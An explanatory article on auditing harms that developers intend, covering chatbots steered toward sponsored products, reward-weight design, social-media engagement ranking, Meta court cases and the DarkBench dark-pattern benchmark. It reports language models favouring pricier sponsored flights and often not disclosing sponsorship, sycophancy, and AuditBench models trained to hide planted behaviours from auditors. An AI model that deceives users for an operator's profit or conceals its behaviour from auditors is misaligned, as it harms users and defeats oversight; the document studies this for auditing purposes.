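# Detecting harms that a model's developer deliberately trained it to produce

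## What is a developer-intended harm, and why do ordinary audits miss it?

A developer-intended harm is harm to an AI system's users that comes from behaviour the developer chose, or from an objective the developer kept despite knowing the harm was likely. An AI audit is a structured examination of a system, and sometimes of the company behind it, against a standard for how it should behave. AI auditing methods developed mostly around faults, such as an unnoticed bias or a safeguard that criminals can bypass. A developer usually benefits from learning about faults, but not from learning about behaviour that earns it money.

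*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a booking assistant. The researchers asked 23 language models to recommend flights for a booking company. The company's instructions, which customers never saw, named a few airlines that paid it a commission and asked the model to favour them, but did not require it to. When the model had to choose between two flights, one of them sponsored and nearly twice the price of the other, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Among the leading models, the rates ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The researchers drew the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for particular brands cannot explain the result. In a second experiment, the models volunteered a sponsored flight to customers who had asked for a different one. They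 did not lie about prices, durations or stopovers, but on average they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time.

The models were able to serve the customer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, except where the sponsored product was itself harmful. The models favored sponsored products because the company had instructed them to, so a tester who reported the more expensive flights to the company as a defect would be describing behavior it intended.

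Companies already have a motive to train such harms into their models. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) points out that shopping sites charge sellers a share of the sale price, so they earn more when a customer picks a more expensive version of the same product. Perplexity, Microsoft and Google have put advertising into AI products, and Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* notes that OpenAI announced its own ad tests in January 2026.

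### Where an aim can enter

A chatbot goes through several steps before it reaches users, and at each one somebody makes a choice that can serve an aim. Often one company trains the model and another, like the booking company, builds a product on it. The developer of a harm is whichever company made the choice that led to it.

The first step is pretraining, in which the company trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. The network learns facts and associations at this stage, so a company could add thousands of pages that praise a sponsor or remove pages that criticise it. Documents can also shape how a model behaves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) further trained a finished open model on 40,000 invented documents about a fictitious model with a certain habit. The real model showed the habit when a prompt gave it the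 fictitious model's name.

The company then fine-tunes the network by training it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Whoever picks the examples decides what counts as good. Sheshadri and colleagues also used fine-tuning, mixing 3,000 conversations that showed the habit with 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model would behave normally most of the time.

In reinforcement learning the model writes responses of its own and a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less, rates them. Companies combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind its own, among them whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and explains that the relative weights shape the behaviour that comes out. In the simplest form the total is a weighted sum:

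R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose the booking company scores each answer for helpfulness and for expected revenue. The cheap flight earns 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for revenue, while the expensive one earns 0.7 and 0.8. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and revenue a weight of w, training favours the expensive flight when 0.7 + 0.8w exceeds 0.9 + 0.2w, or when w is greater than one third. Nobody has to write down that the assistant should sell more expensive flights, because the aim is set by a single number in a training configuration. Training then spreads the effects of that number through billions of unlabelled model weights. The same calculation applies if the company replaces revenue with engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as time spent, messages sent or days returned.

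The system prompt is much easier to change. It contains instructions that the operator places before the user's conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Wu and colleagues introduced the commission through the system prompt in their experiment. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) cites reports of mental-health applications whose prompts had them promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising.

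A developer can build an aim into the product layer around the model without changing the model itself. This layer includes search tools, filters, memory, and the rules that decide which model answers which customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a simulation to study a shopping assistant that chooses which question to ask. If the sponsor's flight has a generous luggage allowance, the assistant asks about luggage and never asks about price. The customer answers truthfully and the recommender follows the answer, but the customer can still end up with the worse flight. The recommender receives no information about sponsorship, so a search of the model for a hidden preference would find nothing.

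The last step is choosing which version to release. Companies commonly do this with an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI says its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If a company trains ten candidates without any commercial purpose but releases the one that brings people back most often, it has still selected for engagement, and the effect accumulates if it does this at every update. OpenAI released the April 2025 ChatGPT update partly because of favourable A/B results, then withdrew it within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or of their interests.

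### Four degrees of intent

For developer-intended harm, it hardly matters whether an AI system can itself intend anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) observes that the intention may be the designer's, and that foreseeability of harm can partly substitute for intention, as in the law of negligence. The booking assistant, for example, can carry out the company's plan without having one of its own. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) does attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but it still holds the designers responsible for safety.

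A company's state of mind comes in degrees, and each leaves different evidence.

| Degree | In the case of the booking assistant | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The company wants customers to buy the dearer flight and instructs or trains the assistant to sell it | The instruction, a reward for sponsored sales, the contract with the airline |
| Harm foreseen | The company rewards revenue per conversation; it has no wish for customers to overpay but expects that they will | A forecast, risk review or staff message from before the launch |
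| Harm tolerated | The company learns after the launch that customers overpay, and keeps the objective | A complaint, test result or warning, followed by a decision to change nothing |
| Accident | The assistant prefers famous airlines because its training text does, and nobody at the company knows | Complete records with no warning in them, and a correction soon after the news arrives |

Developer-intended harm includes harm that the developer aimed to cause, harm it foresaw, and harm it tolerated after a warning that made further harm look likely. The definition excludes accidental harm.

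Criminal law ranks culpability in a similar way. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes acting purposely (one aims to cause the result), knowingly (one is aware that the result is practically certain), recklessly (one consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk) and negligently (one should have been aware of such a risk). The categories match only loosely, since tolerated harm may begin as recklessness and become knowledge once the company's own tests confirm the damage, and an accident can be negligent or blameless. But two of the code's rules are useful to an auditor. Proof of a higher grade also serves as proof of a lower one, so a document showing purpose is enough to establish any of the four. And awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believed otherwise, so a company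 that strongly suspected harm and avoided running the test that would have confirmed it would struggle to claim it didn't know.

A developer may foresee a harm, or learn of it later and tolerate it, and only the date of the evidence distinguishes the two. An undated memo about customers overpaying doesn't show which happened. Even a dated memo may not have reached the team that set the objective, since that team may have no contact with the one that measured the harm.

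An assistant's output is a poor guide to whether its developer intended a harm, as an experiment by the researchers Zac and Gal shows. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. Some used ordinary online search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer shoppers towards more expensive products. Shoppers who used any of the chatbots, including those with no instruction to upsell, spent more than those who searched for themselves. The instructed version had the largest effect, over one euro on average. The extra money did not buy better-rated goods in any group, though user ratings are only a rough measure of quality. Zac and Gal trace part of the effect to the chatbots' tendency to promote established brands. Higher spending therefore does not show that a developer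 intended it. Nor would the size of the increase, because a cautious deliberate push could easily be weaker than a strong accidental one. Srivastav and colleagues make the same point about manipulation in general, which a company can plant but which can also emerge unplanned when training rewards a model for pleasing people.

Behaviour can provide circumstantial evidence of intent. If an auditor could change which airline pays for sponsorship, and the model's recommendation changed to match, it would be hard to believe the bias was an accident. But outside auditors rarely have the control over sponsorship that this experiment requires.

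Whether a company overcharged a customer on purpose affects how the problem can be fixed, even if the difference may seem irrelevant to the customer. The company will probably fix a mistake that an auditor reports privately, but it will not fix something it intended, so the auditor then needs a regulator, a court or the public.

### What an auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort audits by the access the developer gives the auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access, as they define it, adds the model's weights, its internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing an answer) and the ability to train the model further as an experiment. Outside-the-box access covers training data, reward signals, code, test results and internal documents.

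Black-box access can show that the booking assistant mentions the more expensive flight first. White-box access might reveal an internal feature that responds to the sponsor's name, if training put one there, but it would not show who wanted it. Neither kind of access includes the revenue weight, the A/B results or the memos. Casper and colleagues note that datasets and training details can help trace a risk to an intentional choice, and that internal evaluation reports show how the developer responded to what it found. Evidence of that response distinguishes a tolerated harm from an accident.

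Documents alone are not enough, because a memo can describe a plan that the engineers never carried out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited.

Three more terms recur in the research. An LLM judge is a language model that labels another model's outputs, for instance as manipulative or harmless, when there are too many for people to read. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour so that they can test audit methods on it. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know the planted behaviour try to find it. AuditBench combines all three. Its 56 model organisms have 14 hidden behaviours among them, including flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, and all had extra training not to confess. The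 investigator, also a language model, questions a target and makes up to ten guesses, and an LLM judge decides whether any of them is right. The guesses can be scored because the researchers planted the behaviour and so know the right answer. With a commercial product, if anyone knows the right answer, it is the developer.

### How ordinary audits fail

Ordinary audits miss developer-intended harms partly because auditors are looking for other things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a detailed proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, lists four kinds of risk: misuse by malicious people, unintended system behaviour, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Behaviour that the developer intended and the user did not doesn't clearly fit any of them. The last category could cover a companion chatbot that makes lonely people dependent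 on it, whether or not its developer intended this, but it would not cover an assistant that recommends an overpriced flight. The proposal discusses companies' conflict of interest over safety at length and calls for the most demanding audits to rule out deception as well as error. But it focuses mainly on companies that cut corners while building a good product, and much less on harm that is part of the product. Similarly, the OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a release in 2025 dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users.

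Audits can also miss these harms because of the standard they use. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors verify a company's claims and compare its conduct with its stated policies, with regulations and with industry practice. Where there is little relevant law or established practice, auditors rely mostly on the policy the company wrote itself. If the booking company's specification lets the assistant highlight partner offers, recommending the more expensive flight complies with it, and an LLM judge working from that specification will pass the behaviour thousands of times.

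The developer also decides what the auditor gets to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access and depended on companies' goodwill for it. Some also depended on the companies for funding, and evaluators typically worked under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires more. They note that Google, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed that testing inputs and outputs would always be better than access to source code.

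Evaluators can have generous access to a model and still not see what would reveal a developer-intended harm. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, third-party evaluators have typically tested model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) through a programming interface. Testing a checkpoint this way leaves out the booking company's system prompt, its choice of questions and its commission. Charnock and colleagues favour a newer arrangement, the embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. The evaluation group METR carried out the first in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research followed with six days at OpenAI that summer. Evaluators with this kind of access could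 examine reward weights and launch decisions, but so far embedded assessments have had a different purpose. The paper concentrates on the risks of AI that companies use internally, and although it wants assessments to widen later, it does not recommend starting with commercial aims towards users. The yearly independent audit that Illinois now requires of large developers likewise checks compliance with a law about catastrophic risk.

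Finally, the developer often knows the test. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, remark that companies are usually told of a regulatory audit or can easily detect it, so they can adjust their answers. Their example is advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Internal documents cited in a Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2025), show that Meta learned that Japanese regulators checked for scam advertisements by typing keywords and celebrity names into its public Ad Library. Staff identified the most popular searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the suspicious results, with the stated aim of making such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers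 that Meta had feared.

Meta's spokesman replied that removing scams from the library is not misleading, since the company also removes them from its platforms, and that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. That would hold if the searches were a fair sample of the advertisements, but they were not, because Meta had chosen them to match the regulators' own. The same documents are also evidence of how far Meta intended the harm. In Meta's tests in markets that required identity checks, scam advertisements immediately fell by up to 29%. The company estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus as much as 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to do so only where the law required it. The spokesman called verification one measure among many and "not a silver bullet". On the evidence that Reuters describes, Meta tolerated this harm after a warning, and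 a regulator who could only search the library could not have known about the warning.

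## What have audits of recommender systems revealed about engagement objectives?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. The large social media companies have long ranked their feeds by predicted engagement, so outsiders have had years to study what this objective does to users. A whistleblower and several lawsuits have also made some of the companies' internal records public. Researchers can therefore compare what auditors inferred from outside with what staff knew at the time, which they cannot do for most chatbots.

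### How a feed ranks posts

When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts and predicts, from past behaviour, how likely this user is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is the value the company puts on that action. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first. The sum has the same form as the booking assistant's reward signal, except that a feed recalculates it constantly to sort other people's posts.

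Twitter, now called X, released its ranking code in March 2023. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like was worth half a retweet (Twitter's term for sharing a post) and a reply was worth 27 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the company's later weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply.

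Halving the weight on replies can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a friend's holiday photograph and a political jibe could each appear at the top of someone's feed. The example below uses Twitter's weights and invented probabilities.

| | Photograph | Political jibe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 4% |
| Chance of a retweet | 4% | 1% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 1% |
| Score when a reply counts 27 | 0.275 | 0.300 |
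| Score when a reply counts 13.5 | 0.208 | 0.165 |

With the earlier weights, the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.275, and the jibe scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.01 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.300. The jibe ranks first whenever the weight on replies is above 22. This can happen even if nobody at the company likes political quarrels. A team might raise the weight because it wants more conversation, and then find that people reply most to posts that annoy them.

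A large weight may also reflect how rare an action is, because a rare action needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. Social Media Today lists a weight of 75 for a reply that the original author then engages with, but such exchanges are rare. Twitter kept the prediction models and their data private, so outsiders could not calculate how likely each action was. Narayanan adds that the released code did not include the weights, because the company adjusts them often and stores them separately. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Only Twitter could know how many more people saw those posts as a result, and only if it had run an A/B test.

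### Test accounts and donated data

Most platforms don't publish their weights, so auditors have to infer how a recommender works from what its feed shows. One way is to create automated accounts and control everything they do. For a 2021 investigation of TikTok, the *Wall Street Journal* set up more than 100 of them and assigned each an age, a location and a set of interests. The accounts signaled their interests only by lingering on some videos or rewatching them. One account lingered on sad videos. After 224 videos and about 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

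Because the account gave no other sign of its interests, the experiment is good evidence that viewing time alone can steer the feed. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than bots. That is a fair objection to claims about how many teenagers see such a feed, but not to the finding that the system responds to viewing time. The experiment also does not establish the system's objective, because a company that wanted only to please its users, and took long viewing as a sign of pleasure, could have built a feed that behaved the same way.

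In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues made bots behave more realistically by having them replay the viewing histories of real YouTube users. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the users did, and the difference was largest for users who watched a lot of partisan videos. An auditor who had looked only at what those users watched might have blamed the recommender for the users' own choices.

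Other auditors ask users to donate their data. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation recruited 22,722 volunteers, whose browser extension recorded more than 500 million recommended videos on YouTube. The extension added a button for rejecting a recommendation. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group, or no signal for the control group. The researchers then counted how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to the rejected ones. Compared with no signal, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%.

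Random assignment allowed the study to measure the buttons' effect on real people's accounts, although people who volunteer for Mozilla are unlikely to be typical users. The study provides less evidence about why the buttons are weak. YouTube may give predicted viewing far more weight than complaints, or it may apply a complaint only to one video and not to its subject. YouTube supported the second explanation in its reply, saying that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers. Mozilla could not check this without seeing how YouTube uses the signals.

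### Does engagement ranking give people what they want?

Companies often defend engagement ranking by saying that people engage with what they like. A feed may also be full of anger because the user follows angry people, so Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tried to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from that of users' own choices.

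Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, keeping them hidden during collection. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

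The engagement-ranked tweets were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the typical variation among tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The ranking also selected tweets that were more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24), and participants felt worse about that side after reading them (by 0.17). One of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses turned out wrong. They expected the engagement feed to leave people happier and less angry, since a company that wants users to return would presumably want them in a good mood. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

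Participants liked tweets from the engagement-ranked feed slightly more overall than tweets from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the engagement-ranked feed's political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. So Twitter could not treat extra time as a sign that people were getting what they wanted, at least for political tweets.

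The researchers also built an alternative feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of about twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. Most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, while the proportion of tweets attacking the other side hardly changed. Anyone who calls engagement ranking harmful has to say what it should be compared with, and users' stated preferences are not a neutral standard either.

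Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranking first showed them. Still, the study comes closer than the test accounts to measuring what an engagement objective adds to a person's own choices. Its data cannot show which weight produced the anger, or whether anyone at Twitter knew about it.

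### What Facebook's documents added

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, regulators and Congress. Some of them concerned a 2018 change to the news feed, which Facebook had presented as a way to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. The *Journal* reported that under the change, a like earned one point, a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment thirty.

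Facebook's researchers warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted long chains of people would reshare, and Facebook did so for political and health material. In April 2020 they suggested extending the change. According to an internal note, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with the interactions measure. The test accounts and surveys could not supply this kind of dated record of a warning, a proposed remedy and a reason for holding back. The records suggest that Facebook tolerated the harm.

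The documents also record the effects of changing a weight. The *Washington Post* reported that from 2017 Facebook counted emoji reactions, including the angry face, as worth five likes. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook cut the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and an internal document recorded no loss of activity. This internal experiment showed that the weighting had caused some of the harm, which outsiders could only investigate indirectly. It also suggests that the company had tolerated some of the harm without a commercial need.

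Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushes angry content for profit, because advertisers do not want to appear beside it. That responds to the charge that Facebook wanted people to be angry, but not to the weaker charge that it knew of the effect and was slow to give up the objective. Leaked documents have a weakness as evidence, because the leaker chooses which ones to copy. At a trial, the company can answer with its own documents and witnesses.

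### What juries and judges have found

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman known as Kaley. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. The jury awarded $3 million each in compensatory and punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of the total. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

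The jury saw an internal document about recruiting young users, which said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that eleven-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is thirteen. Zuckerberg answered that safety had always been a priority, and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. The companies also argued that no science shows social media causes mental illness. They pointed to abuse at home and noted that Kaley's therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

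Negligence is the lowest grade of culpability, and a company can be negligent without knowing about the harm. The punitive damages imply something more serious, because California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include consciously disregarding other people's safety. But the verdict concerns one person's injuries and is not final. The trial judge refused a new trial in June, but ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

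A case in New Mexico went further into what Meta knew. In March, a jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times through what it told or failed to tell young users about its platforms' risks. The penalties, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation, came to $375 million. A judge then heard the state's claim that the platforms were a public nuisance. In August, the judge found in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta had knowingly built its platforms to maximize engagement, partly by means that harm teenagers.

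The judge relied partly on Meta's presentations. A chart in one from May 2020 showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent. The same presentation described teenagers as "very vulnerable" to novelty and reward, because the part of the brain that restrains them is still developing. An August 2022 study of late-night use found that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. According to a June 2023 presentation, teenagers had worse safety experiences than adults, and engagement played an especially large part in ranking their feeds. Witnesses also said an internal report showed that Meta knew by 2018 that autoplay and endless scrolling were "addictive-like". One expert testified that people inside Meta regarded such features as dark patterns, meaning designs that get users to do what they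 would not choose if informed and unpressured.

Together, these records show that Meta kept an engagement objective for teenagers after its own researchers had described the danger, but not that it wanted teenagers to lose sleep or become depressed. Narayanan testified as an expert witness that Meta could have ranked posts by other goals, such as safety or long-term value, and that it commonly judged changes by very short experiments. If Meta had alternatives, its engagement objective looks more like a choice, which is relevant to intent. Short experiments are also likely to detect extra viewing sooner than harm that builds up over years.

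The case also showed that an auditor would have learned little from Meta's own safety reporting. Meta publishes figures on how common violations of its content rules are. Nathaniel Lubin, another of the state's experts, testified that these figures measure the company against its own ability to detect problems, and the judge held that they did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. They are also unsuited to detecting developer-intended harm, because a feed that keeps a child awake until three in the morning doesn't raise them if every video follows the rules.

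The judge wrote that Meta's platforms have real value and that other companies contributed to the harm, and cited a survey in which 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily and 50% used Instagram. The judge still ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the damage, and limited users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order set no deadline for the new measures and that Meta said it would appeal.

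### What Meta's settlement with the states requires

On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The states had alleged that it designed features to encourage compulsive use by children, misled the public about the risks and unlawfully collected data from children under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, had testified that Meta put profit before safety. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) quotes him as saying that if users step away, "they are not going to make any money". Because the case settled, the jury never weighed his testimony or decided whether the allegations were true. Meta denied them and admitted no wrongdoing.

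News reports of the settlement's size range from $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the figures in the agreement, which a judge approved on the day of the announcement.

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments over ten years | $11.66 billion |
| Instalments that depend on Meta's competitors | $5.02 billion |
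| Older complaints about Facebook data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Maximum | $17.21 billion |

Meta is therefore certain to pay only about $12.2 billion. It owes the conditional instalments only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under similar restrictions and the richest of them must also make comparable payments. The states' figure of up to $17.1 billion matches the table if legal costs are excluded. Meta (2026) put the total at about $18 billion and listed Texas among the participants. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that Texas made a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, which accounts for most of the difference.

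Under the agreement, teenagers get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and six in the morning, unless a parent lifts the limits. Messages and videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count towards the two hours. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers and let them choose a chronological feed. Under the announced terms, Meta still chooses the weights in the personalised feed. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote critics who point out that infinite scroll remains and that the deal relies on parents instead of changing algorithms designed to keep children on the apps. Meta called the agreement a new standard for the industry and urged its rivals to adopt it.

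The settlement does provide for an independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of attorneys general and paid by Meta. The auditor has outside-the-box access that none of the researchers discussed so far had, including access to raw data, internal documents and communications, and staff, though Meta may withhold legally privileged material. The auditor reports every year for five years. Meta must correct any serious weakness under a plan the auditor approves, but it does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The full reports are confidential, and the public gets a summary.

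New Mexico had also asked its court for an independent monitor. Swift (2026), a legal reporter, describes the auditor as something the other states won by negotiation and New Mexico failed to get. But the auditor's job is to check that Meta carries out the agreed measures, so an auditor could confirm that the night-time block works without examining how much weight Meta gives to a teenager's predicted viewing time during the day. The agreement also forbids Meta to mislead people about its safety features for teenagers, but the audit doesn't cover that promise.

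### When a platform cooperates with researchers

Litigation is slow and produces documents only after people have been hurt. A platform can also invite outside researchers to study it. In the largest such project, which began in 2020, Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the American presidential election. Meta did not pay the academics and could not veto their conclusions, but its own staff handled the raw data.

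In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes, including hostility to the other side, did not change significantly. Meta presented the project's first results as further evidence that its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation.

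In a 2024 letter to *Science*, which had published the study, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had changed the standard feed during the experiment as part of emergency measures to limit misinformation around the election. They estimated that the share of news from untrustworthy sources that users saw fell by about a quarter. The experiment may therefore have understated the effects of the ordinary ranking, because the control group's feed contained less untrustworthy news than usual. Guess and colleagues defended their findings and said they had warned that a different algorithm or period might give different results.

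Meta had publicly announced the emergency measures, and we need not assume it wanted to distort the study. But an experiment on a live platform compares whatever versions the company is running at the time, so outsiders need a full record of the changes to know what they have measured. Milli and colleagues raise a separate limitation. Giving some users a chronological feed does not change what everyone else writes, and if people have learned to write posts that do well in the engagement ranking, the chronological feed will contain those posts too. A null result from such an experiment cannot rule out this effect of the ranking on what people write.

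Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as its independent observer, judged the research sound but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. He called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said that "researchers don't know what they don't know". Meta's staff understood the company's data and code far better than the academics did, and had no clear incentive to reveal everything they knew.

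## How are dark patterns and attention-holding behaviour measured in chatbots?

Researchers first measured dark patterns on websites. In 2019 Arunesh Mathur and colleagues ran a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, over about 11,000 shopping sites. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) recounts that they found dark patterns on 11% of the sites. This kind of count measures how common certain designs are, but not whether a design such as a countdown timer makes people buy more.

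Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran experiments to measure how dark patterns affect people's choices. They offered people a dubious service and compared those who saw dark patterns with a control group who did not. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that mild dark patterns more than doubled the chance that people would sign up and often went unnoticed, while aggressive ones provoked distrust.

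Neither method establishes purpose. A shop might have copied its countdown timer from a template, and the timer would hurry buyers as much as one the owner had planned. Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition covers interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", obstruct their preferences or manipulate them. By that definition, a crawler can only find candidate dark patterns, because it cannot detect what the designers knew.

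The US Federal Trade Commission had access to internal records when it sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company had signed people up to Prime, its paid membership, without proper consent and had made cancelling needlessly difficult. Anyone could count the steps needed to cancel, which the commission put at four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The internal records showed that staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's very long poem, and one document described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world". The commission also alleged that managers had slowed or rejected simpler designs because they would cost Amazon money. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, days into the trial and without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury weighed the documents. Even so, evidence that a company rejected a simpler design for financial reasons reveals much more about its purpose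 than the number of clicks.

The purpose behind a dark pattern is harder to infer in chatbots, because nobody writes most of the replies in advance. Shi and colleagues therefore define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies "whether intentional or emergent". Auditors can apply this definition to a conversation without seeing company records, but a pattern that meets it may be unintentional.

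### How DarkBench works

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to count dark patterns in chatbots, is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, with 660 prompts. The researchers defined six categories of dark pattern and wrote example prompts meant to provoke each one. They then used language models to generate more prompts in the same style, which they reviewed and sometimes reworded.

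Fourteen models from five companies each answered every prompt once, which gave 9,240 short conversations. Three LLM judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then labelled each conversation for dark patterns.

| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | The model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase or summarise | 79% |
| User retention | It tries to foster a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
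| Harmful generation | It writes something dangerous, such as an essay in favour of starvation diets | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | It presents itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | It makes its own developer's products look better than others | 29% |
| Sycophancy | It is untruthful in order to reinforce the user's beliefs | 13% |

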